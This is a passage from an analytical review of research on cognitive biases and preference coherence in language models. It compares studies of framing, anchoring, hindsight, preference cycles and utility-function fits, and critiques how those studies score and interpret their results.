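- Five vignettes may not represent the 1,000 available for each bias.
- Kraishan's models were newer and had been through more recent training.

The two scores also have different denominators. Malberg and colleagues usually divide by the larger of the two answers, while Kraishan divides by the range of the scale. A change from 2 to 1 on a 7-point scale therefore scores 0.50 in the first study and 0.17 in the second. The choice of denominator affects the measured size of a bias but not its direction.

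The order of subtraction could change the sign of the bias score. Malberg and colleagues subtract the treatment answer from the control answer, and Kraishan does the opposite. In the framing test, the control version has the positive description, so people give lower ratings in the treatment version. If higher numbers mean better ratings, Malberg and colleagues need *k* = 1 to give this human-like drop a positive score. With the same *k*, Kraishan's formula would give it a negative score.

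Kraishan reports applying the collection's value of *k* "as specified" and says that positive scores mean human-like shifts. Both statements can be true only if Kraishan adjusted for the reversed subtraction somewhere, and the paper mentions no such adjustment. The averages give some reason to worry that it was not made. Malberg and colleagues found +0.41 for framing, +0.33 for loss aversion, +0.15 for confirmation, +0.11 for availability and +0.07 for escalation. Kraishan found negative averages for all five, and those for confirmation and escalation are nearly identical in size to Malberg and colleagues' averages.

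Anchoring, the only bias with the same sign in both studies, may be a special case. Malberg and colleagues' full formula can measure how far each answer is from a reference point such as the anchor, so reversing the subtraction would not simply flip the result. Kraishan's formula has no term for the anchor, and it measures a pull toward the anchor correctly only if *k* reflects whether the anchor is above or below the model's usual answer.

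None of this proves a mistake, since newer models may really have reversed. Kraishan has released the code and data, so someone could check. Until someone does, the reversed framing effect is doubtful evidence that training overshot. But the size of the framing shift does not depend on its direction, and on these five vignettes, the wording still strongly affected the responses of models from 2025.

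Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, gave vignettes from the same collection to three models at temperature 0. From control to treatment, they reported average shifts of −4.3 percentage points for GPT-4o-mini, −7.7 for Llama 3.3 70B and −2.7 for Qwen2.5 72B. Malberg and colleagues had found positive average scores for GPT-4o-mini and Qwen2.5 72B. The results need not conflict, because the scoring differs, and a raw shift ignores which way people would move.

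### Framing problems that a model can calculate

Knipper, Knipper and colleagues (2025), in *The Bias is in the Details*, found that some models resisted framing very well. They collected 2.8 million answers from 45 models, including GPT-4.1, o4-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Between 17.8% and 57.3% of each model's answers fitted a human bias. Resistance to framing, the share of answers that did not fit that bias, ranged from 0.13 in Qwen2.5 1.5B, a very small model, to 0.94 in o4-mini.

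In one of their examples, the user must choose between a surgeon with an 11% mortality rate and one with an 83% success rate. The first surgeon is better, since 89% of that surgeon's patients survive, but people may be drawn to the stated success rate. A model that chooses the first surgeon might have subtracted 11% from 100%, or it might favor options described negatively, which would be a reversed framing effect. The resistance score counts both cases as resistance, along with irrelevant answers.

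Kraishan argues that high resistance and a reversed effect are compatible. The surgeon example suggests a simpler explanation for why the studies differ, which is that a model can calculate the answer. Knipper and colleagues found that models trained to reason did better on framing than others of similar size but showed no comparable gain on the other biases. Qwen2.5 32B scored 0.60 for resistance, and a version trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning scored 0.87.

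Ge and colleagues' gambles also allowed calculation, and framing hardly affected the choices of the reasoning models they tested. Kraishan's framing vignettes instead called for a rating of how good a result is. A model can work out that 20% failure means 80% success, but it still has to judge whether 80% deserves a 5 or a 6. Reasoning may therefore remove a framing effect mainly where it leads to a definite answer.

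Even when a question has a definite answer, a model's response can change with the wording, at least in smaller models. *Framing QA* (Kim, Bean and colleagues, 2026) tested nine open models, with between 3.8 billion and 70 billion parameters, on many wordings of questions about legal, financial and medical cases and robot tasks. In one legal case, someone wants to sue a national chain after its local branch closed. The questions include "Is this a courts question?" and "This is not a courts question, correct?", as well as versions that suggest a wrong category. A model could have high average accuracy and still almost never answer every wording of a case correctly.

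That standard is strict because each case with yes-or-no questions has at least 54 variants. A model that answered correctly 95% of the time, with random errors, would get all 54 right in only about 6% of cases (0.95⁵⁴ ≈ 0.06). Near-zero consistency on this measure can therefore come from occasional mistakes as well as from a strong response to framing.

### A vote that two wordings describe differently

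The largest framing effect of 2026 appears in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models* (Wang and Zhang, 2026). Wang and Zhang gave 82 models from 11 families, including 18 GPT and 14 Claude models, two descriptions of a life-or-death vote, and asked each model 20 times per description. In the vote, everyone in the world must choose A or B. People who choose A always survive, while people who choose B die if too few others choose it.

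The models chose B in 4.3% of trials with one description, which opens with the guarantee that choosing A means survival. They chose B in 68.8% of trials with the other, which leaves out that guarantee and adds that everyone will survive if more than half choose B. The share of B choices rose from 0% to 100% for Mistral's models, but only from 25% to 35% for DeepSeek's.

This gap of 64.5 percentage points is larger than the 50 points in the original disease problem, but it is less clearly an inconsistency. Readers of the second description must infer that people who choose A survive even if A wins. The best choice also depends on what others do. Someone who wants everyone to live has more reason to choose B if a majority seems likely to do the same, and a description that emphasizes universal survival may make that majority more likely. Someone with stable values could therefore respond differently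 to the two descriptions, provided that everyone else was reading the same description as they were.

Wang and Zhang found that many models were very sensitive to the wording, but they did not test people, so their result cannot show whether the models' answers shifted more or less than people's would, or even in the same direction.

### Anchoring and hindsight in newer models

The evidence on anchoring is also divided. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (Jhang, 2026) describes two studies. Huang and colleagues (not the team behind *CogBias*) tested 11 models in 2025 and found that larger models and reasoning models were less susceptible to anchors. But Lou and Sun (2026) found that anchoring persisted in stronger GPT models, even when they told the models to reason step by step or to ignore the anchor.

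The type of anchor could explain some of this disagreement, because some anchors are irrelevant and others, like Jones and Steinhardt's, carry information about the answer. It is unclear which type the business vignettes use. In one, a marketing manager is first asked whether to spend more than 87% of a budget on a promotion, and then how much to spend. The model might reasonably take the first question as a sign that 87% is realistic.

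Jhang separated the two types by presenting the same numbers either as the output of a random generator or as figures from a reliable source. The questions had factual answers, and the anchors were 1.5 times the true value and the true value divided by 1.5. The strength of anchoring is

ln(estimate after high anchor / estimate after low anchor) / ln(high anchor / low anchor)

An index of 0 means the anchors made no difference, and an index of 1 means the estimates moved in proportion to them. If the true value is 900, the anchors are 1,350 and 600. A model that estimates 945 and 855 has an index of about 0.12.

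This study tested stronger models than Kraishan did, such as GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. With random anchors, GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 had small average indices. The much smaller Qwen3-8B had an index of about 0.95, so its estimates followed the random numbers almost completely. Its index fell to 0.34 when Jhang asked for five weighted estimates instead of one. The same change raised the index of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b from 0.04 to 0.20, so a method that reduces anchoring in one model may increase it in another.

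Knowledge probably explains part of the newer models' success. In preliminary tests, GPT-6.1 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash already knew so many of the answers that Jhang dropped the formal anchoring tests for them. But nobody can know the correct share of an imaginary marketing budget, which may be why Kraishan still found anchoring in every model. Testing the newest models on such questions would show whether they ignore irrelevant numbers or just know more facts.

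Jhang also tested for hindsight bias, the tendency to think that an outcome was more predictable once it has happened. Each model first estimated how likely an outcome was. In a separate conversation, Jhang told the model that the outcome had occurred, but instructed it to set that aside and estimate the probability from the situation alone. People's estimates usually rise after they learn the outcome, but those of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash fell on average, perhaps by only a few percentage points.

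The direction of Jhang's result is easy to verify because the score is the later estimate minus the earlier one. This makes it better evidence of a reversed bias than Kraishan's framing result, though Jhang had planned to test only for a rise and reports the falls as a secondary finding. The instruction to set the outcome aside seems to have contributed to the falls. Without it, Claude Sonnet 5.5's estimates were 3.9 points higher, which suggests the model overcorrected when told to ignore what it knew. Jhang did not establish the cause, and the models may have seen some of the situations in training. *CogBias* reports a similar problem with prompts meant to correct judgment biases, which lowered the models' rate of agreement with their control answers by 4.4 percentage points.

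## Whether the shift was a trend toward coherence

Recent models still change some answers when the wording changes, and not always in the direction people do, but their choices could be growing more coherent overall. The disappearance of GPT-3's CRT errors in later models might then have been an early sign of this trend.

### Who has claimed such a trend

In June 2023, Hagendorff and Fabi called ChatGPT and GPT-4 "hyperrational", but they were describing answers to puzzles. The same year, the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein proposed nearly the opposite. Under his hot mess theory of intelligence, the behavior of more intelligent entities tends to be less coherent and harder to explain by a single goal.

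Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) claimed directly that coherence grows with scale. In *Utility Engineering*, they wrote that language models appear to form "increasingly coherent value structures" as they become more capable. The Center for AI Safety, where several of them worked, repeated the claim for a general audience in the AI Safety Newsletter issue *Utility Engineering and EnigmaEval*. *How AI Systems Think About Education* (2026) cites the finding as a reason not to regard language models as neutral tools.

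Mazeika and colleagues based their claim on choices between outcomes, not on puzzles. The oldest OpenAI model on their main list is GPT-3.5 Turbo, so their results do not cover the step from text-davinci-003 to ChatGPT, when most of the puzzle errors disappeared. The loss of those errors can be read as growing coherence only if one assumes that solving puzzles and choosing consistently improve together.

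### Consistency in spending

Economists can test whether a person's purchases fit one set of preferences without knowing what those preferences are. Suppose a shopper has 100 points to spend on two goods. When good A costs 1 point per unit and good B costs 2, the shopper buys 20 units of A and 40 of B. When A costs 2 and B costs 1, the shopper buys 40 of A and 20 of B.

At the first prices, the chosen bundle costs 1 × 20 + 2 × 40 = 100, and the other would have cost 1 × 40 + 2 × 20 = 80. At the second prices, the chosen bundle costs 2 × 40 + 1 × 20 = 100, and the other would have cost 2 × 20 + 1 × 40 = 80.

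Each time, the shopper could have bought the other bundle and had 20 points left over for more of both goods. The first purchase therefore implies that the shopper prefers 20 of A and 40 of B to the other bundle, and the second implies the opposite. No stable preferences can explain both purchases if the shopper always wants more of each good.

The critical cost efficiency index measures how serious such conflicts are, on a scale from 0 to 1. In this example it is 0.80, because the conflict disappears if a purchase counts as evidence against another bundle only when that bundle would have cost less than 80% as much as the one purchased. A shopper who always spent half the points on each good would score 1, buying 50 of A and 25 of B at the first prices and 25 of A and 50 of B at the second. Each bundle would have cost 125 points at the other prices, so the shopper could not have afforded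 it then.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, gave GPT-3.5 Turbo 25 spending decisions of this kind in each of four settings and repeated each set 100 times. They also tested 347 people from a representative US sample. (A different team tested 18 biases in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.) The table gives the average consistency index.

| What the points buy | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5 with prices restated | GPT-3.5 with 11 listed options |
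|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two risky assets | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and money in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every setting, and 81 to 95 of its 100 sets contained no conflict. The test was hard to pass by luck, since 99.9% of simulated shoppers who chose at random contradicted themselves at least once.

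The original instructions stated prices as "1 point = X units". When Chen and colleagues changed this to "Y points = 1 unit" without changing the budgets, GPT-3.5's average consistency score fell to between 0.698 and 0.901. People's scores also fell, but by less. Under the original wording, GPT-3.5 had reliably bought less of a good as its price rose. This pattern was much weaker under the new wording, and when dividing money with a stranger, GPT-3.5 tended to buy more of whatever had become more expensive. Its scores also fell when it had to pick from 11 listed bundles instead of naming its own.

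A simple arithmetic rule may explain the near-perfect scores better than preferences do. Chen and colleagues estimated the utility function that best fitted the original choices, using a weight for one of the two goods and a substitution parameter for how readily the chooser swaps one for the other. For GPT-3.5, the weight was between 0.50 and 0.52 in all four settings, and the substitution parameter was between 0.46 and 0.53. If both were exactly 0.5, the chooser would divide its points between the goods in proportion to how much of each a point buys. For instance, if a point bought two units of meat or one of tomatoes, the chooser would spend two-thirds of its points on meat.

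A model can apply this rule using only the numbers in the prompt, whatever the goods are. People's estimates differed much more between settings, as expected if they cared whether they were feeding themselves or giving money to a stranger. Reliance on the displayed numbers might also explain why restating the prices was so disruptive, though Chen and colleagues did not test this. They suggest that GPT-3.5 may have defaulted to phrases common in its training text, such as "50-50 split", when the format was unfamiliar.

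The study covers a single model, so it cannot show a trend. That model, which dates from the period when the puzzle errors were disappearing, was almost perfectly consistent under one description and much less consistent under another.

### Choices among 500 outcomes

Mazeika and colleagues wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a kayak" and "Global poverty rates decline by 10%", and asked 23 models of many sizes to choose between pairs of them. They presented each pair in both orders and usually asked each question ten times.

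One of their tests was for preference cycles. A model has a cycle if, for example, it prefers a kayak to a parrot and a parrot to a horse, but a horse to a kayak. No ranking can fit those three choices. A model that chose at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of triples of options, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are cycles. In the largest models, the rate fell below 1%.

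They also tested whether a utility function could predict the choices. In the version they used, each outcome has an average utility *μ* and a variance *σ*², which allows for some randomness. The probability that a model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is

Φ[(*μ*₁ − *μ*₂) / √(*σ*₁² + *σ*₂²)]

where Φ converts the result into a probability using the normal curve. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose outcome 1 about 84% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues fitted the function to some of a model's choices and used it to predict others. The predictions became more accurate as the models grew.

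Several other results support their case:

- The value that larger models placed on a gamble was closer to the average utility of its possible outcomes, as expected utility theory requires. This also held when a model had to work out the probabilities itself, for example when judging an election win by a party whose candidate was not yet known.
- The largest models named their highest-utility option more than 60% of the time when answering open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire.
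- GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini gave similar rankings in seven languages, with different option labels, and after long passages of unrelated computer code.

*Critical Acclaim Orientation in Large Language Models* (2026) adds newer evidence from choices between films. Four larger models ranked films similarly when the question was reworded, with average rank correlations between 0.84 and 0.88. The eight models tested chose more consistently than the standard statistical model of noisy preferences assumes. But films may be an easy case, because a model can apply the critics' ranking instead of forming its own.

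Together, these studies make a good case that large models' choices are far from random and that many can be summarized by a ranking. But part of the decline in cycles could come from models choosing more decisively. A model that has the same ranking throughout but follows it in only 90% of choices will produce a cycle in 9% of triples. At 99%, the rate drops to about 1%. Mazeika and colleagues did find that larger models were more decisive, and they treat this as a separate sign of coherence.

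### A consistent ranking can include a framing effect

A low rate of cycles does not rule out framing effects. In the disease problem, A (certain) and B (the gamble) are worded in terms of lives saved, and C and D are the same two programs worded in terms of deaths. Consider a model with this ranking:

A > B > D > C

Preferring A to B but D to C is the full human framing effect, yet these preferences contain no cycle. A utility function could fit them perfectly by giving A and C different values, even though A and C are the same program described differently.

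To detect the inconsistency, a researcher has to include two descriptions of the same outcome and require them to have the same value. Mazeika and colleagues tested changes of framing, but only in the wording of the question, such as "Which option do you prefer?" and "Which of these choices would you select?" They did not change the descriptions of the outcomes, so GPT-4o's stability in this test does not show that its choices would stay the same if outcomes were described in deaths instead of lives saved.

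The question can also be read in more than one way. It presents the options as "observations about the state of the world" and asks which implied state the model would prefer. Mazeika and colleagues infer from such answers that GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. But the model may be comparing two pieces of news rather than deciding who lives. News that someone has recovered from an illness also implies that the person was ill, and the prompt does not say that choosing one group means the other will die. The ranking could therefore be stable for this question and still poorly predict what the model would do if it had to choose whom to save.

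### Order effects and waiting for money

Even large models sometimes consistently chose option A, or consistently chose option B, regardless of which outcome it contained. Mazeika and colleagues averaged each model's choices over both orders, so a model that always chose A counted as indifferent. They argue that a model expresses indifference by always choosing the same position when it can't declare a tie. They also found that averaging made the utility functions fit much better. Their interpretation is reasonable, but the better fit is weak evidence for it. The utility function has no term for position, so averaging out position effects should improve the fit whatever causes them.

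Results from one experiment on delayed payments run against a simple trend toward coherence. Models chose between $1,000 now and various amounts after delays of one to 60 months. As models became more capable, their choices came closer to hyperbolic discounting, which people also tend to show. In this pattern, the value of a payment falls quickly over short delays and more slowly over long ones.

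In the usual formula, a payment *m* that arrives after *n* months has a present value of *m* / (1 + *kn*). Suppose *k* is 0.1 and the choice is between $1,000 and $1,080 a month later:

- If the first payment is due now, $1,000 is worth $1,000 and $1,080 is worth about $982, so the chooser takes the $1,000.
- If the payments are due in 12 and 13 months, they are worth about $455 and $470, so the chooser prefers to wait for the $1,080.

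Someone who still uses this formula after a year will abandon the plan to wait. Exponential discounting, which reduces value by the same percentage each month, never causes such a reversal. It fitted the larger models less well. Mazeika and colleagues take the result as a sign that larger models give considerable weight to the distant future. It also suggests that one human inconsistency became more pronounced with scale, while cycles became rarer. They did not ask models to choose between two delayed payments, so they did not observe a reversal directly. They also left out models whose answers produced no regular curve.

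### Choices that one utility function cannot explain

Two studies from 2026 challenge the idea that a model has a single utility function. Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested seven open models with up to 35 billion parameters. The models compared jokes, city populations, the half-lives of atoms, and people whom a runaway car might kill.

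Suppose a model's choices come from one ranking plus random noise of the same kind for every item. If it chooses X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 80% of the time, it should choose X over Z at least 80% of the time, because X and Z are further apart in the ranking than Y and Z. All seven models broke this rule more often than chance could explain, even when the wording and order of the options stayed the same.

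The function that Mazeika and colleagues fitted is more flexible because it allows more noise for some outcomes than for others. It can break this condition, so failing the test does not rule the function out. But it cannot produce a cycle in which a model usually picks A over B, B over C, and C over A. Chawla and colleagues report such a cycle in OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly preferred to sacrifice the old woman rather than the athlete.

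Chawla and colleagues propose that such a model behaves as if it had several rankings and used one for each answer. Similarly, a committee's majority votes can form a cycle even when each member has a consistent ranking. In the car dilemmas, one ranking was enough to account for the answers of Google's Gemma 4 31B, while people's answers required the equivalent of 2.6 and those of a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 required almost five. For jokes, Gemma 4 31B's answers required about three.

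Some models needed several rankings even for city populations, which have only one correct order, so conflicting values cannot explain that result. The models were also much smaller than the largest ones Mazeika and colleagues tested, so both studies' findings could be correct for the models they covered.

Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, tested monetary valuations as well as rankings. They gave six models a description of a person's tastes and asked how much that person would pay for particular flights, apartments and hotel rooms. They also asked how much the price of one offer would have to change for the person to find it exactly as appealing as another.

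The two ways of asking should give the same amount. If the person would pay $300 for one flight and $400 for another, and both cost the same, then the better flight could cost $100 more before the person stopped preferring it. Instead, the amounts persistently differed, and no single set of dollar values could reproduce the average answers. A model can therefore rank every flight consistently and still be incoherent about how much better one is than another. However, the models were estimating someone else's preferences, so the study does not directly test their own. The test also assumes that a dollar is worth the same to the person at every price.

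### Consistent rankings and unstable odds

In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) tested the same 12 models for several kinds of inconsistency. Each model chose between investments described by their expected return and risk, and had to answer with a single letter. All 12 always favored an investment with a higher return and lower risk.

Their rankings were also nearly free of cycles. When a model's first two choices implied a third, the third agreed between 86% and 100% of the time. Four models, including GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.6, had perfect scores. (The paper's text gives 95.7% as the lowest score, but its table gives 85.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5.)

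Irrelevant features of the menu still affected the choices. When options A and B were the same investment, most models put nearly all their probability on one letter. This is harmless by itself, since the investor gets the same thing either way. It also fits the idea that models use position to break ties. But position could also affect the value a model attached to an option, so Buchanan and Foster had to average over both orders before measuring the rankings.

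They then added a third investment that was plainly worse than both others. This should not change the odds of choosing A over B, but it did in every model, sometimes by a large factor. Their stability score is 1 if the odds do not change, and GPT-4o averaged 0.301. For a single choice, that score would mean the odds had changed by a factor of about 5.6, enough to turn an even chance into 85%. In the usual decoy effect, the third option makes one particular rival look better. Here the third option was worse than both, and the score ignores the direction of the change, so the models' sensitivity to the added option may not resemble the human effect.

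In three pairs of related models, the larger one was less stable. The last column shows how strongly a difference in value affects the odds.

| Model | Choices that agreed with the implied ranking | Stability when a worse option is added | Response to value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 0.920 | 0.039 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 100% | 0.763 | 0.162 |
| Qwen3 8B | 95.7% | 0.644 | 0.311 |
| Qwen3 14B | 98.3% | 0.322 | 0.632 |
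| GPT-4o mini | 100% | 0.586 | 0.488 |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 0.301 | 0.381 |

The Llama and Qwen results may exaggerate the decline, because a model that responds more strongly to value will show a larger change in its odds even if the third option changes its valuations by the same amount. An extra percentage point of return multiplies the odds by about 1.04 in Llama 3.1 8B and by about 1.9 in Qwen3 14B, before allowing for risk. This difference does not explain the GPT-4o pair, since GPT-4o was less stable than GPT-4o mini even though it responded less strongly to value. Three pairs are too few to establish that coherence declines with size, but in these pairs the models with better rankings were not more stable.

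The models answered without reasoning first, so the results may not apply to models that reason before answering. Buchanan and Foster distinguish reasoning from choosing. They argue that no answer is correct in the abstract when goals conflict, and that a model can reason well without having stable preferences.

### Random errors and repeated errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, use the word "incoherence" in another sense. They ask how much of a model's error comes from randomness. If the same model answers the same question many times, its average error can be divided into two parts:

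error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the typical answer is from the correct one, and variance is how much the answers differ from each other. Error-incoherence is variance divided by total error. It is 0 if a model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its mistakes are entirely random.

The bat-and-ball puzzle shows how error-incoherence, the share of a model's squared error that comes from variance, can rise as the model improves. Suppose one model always says that the ball costs ten cents. The correct answer is five, so its squared error is 25, all of it bias, and its error-incoherence is 0. Another model says five cents nine times out of ten and ten cents once. Its average answer is 5.5 cents, so its squared bias is 0.25, and its variance is 2.25. This model is far more accurate, with a total error of 2.5, but its error-incoherence is 0.9 because most of that error is variance.

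Hägele and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety. The models' errors were more random on questions they reasoned about for longer. This was partly because those questions were harder, but the same pattern appeared when the researchers compared longer and shorter answers to the same question. On a question about being disconnected, Sonnet 4 responded differently in nearly every sample.

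The effect of model size depended on question difficulty. As Qwen3 models grew to 32 billion parameters, their errors on easy general-knowledge questions became less random. On the hardest questions, errors tended to become more random, although Hägele and colleagues describe this trend as noisy. Accuracy improved on both. Averaging several answers made the errors less random. A larger reasoning budget also did so for most models, but only slightly.

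These results count against the idea that larger models are always more coherent, but they do not measure sensitivity to framing. A model that always reversed its choice when the wording changed would show no randomness, and no one could calculate its bias because neither choice is correct. A model that answered at random, but in the same proportions under both descriptions, would be erratic without showing a framing effect.

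### What CRT results can show about coherence

On Hagendorff and colleagues' price puzzles, text-davinci-003 always gave the tempting answer, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 always gave the correct one. The newer models were more accurate but not more consistent, since text-davinci-003 already answered the same way on every puzzle.

The best argument for a link is that some intuitive errors involve inconsistent beliefs. Someone who says that the ball costs ten cents, but accepts that the bat costs a dollar more and that the two cost $1.10 together, holds three beliefs that cannot all be true. The semantic illusions provide better evidence of such conflicts, because a model that made an intuitive error on one had the relevant fact right when asked about it separately. GPT-4 made such errors far less often than text-davinci-003, which suggests that it was better at using what it knew to answer a question.

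That ability could help a model choose consistently. In the disease problem, for example, a model that cannot subtract cannot work out that the two wordings describe the same programs. This may be why reasoning models are least affected by framing when they can reduce the options to numbers.

But a model can do the calculation and still reverse its choice, as GPT-4 did when Talboy and Fuller gave it the disease problem. In Binz and Schulz's tests, GPT-3 failed all three CRT puzzles but chose consistently in the standard test of the certainty effect. GPT-4's reversal was a single pair of answers and GPT-3's consistency was on a single pair of gambles, so neither result describes the model's choices in general. Together they show that success on the puzzles is neither necessary nor sufficient for consistency on a particular choice.
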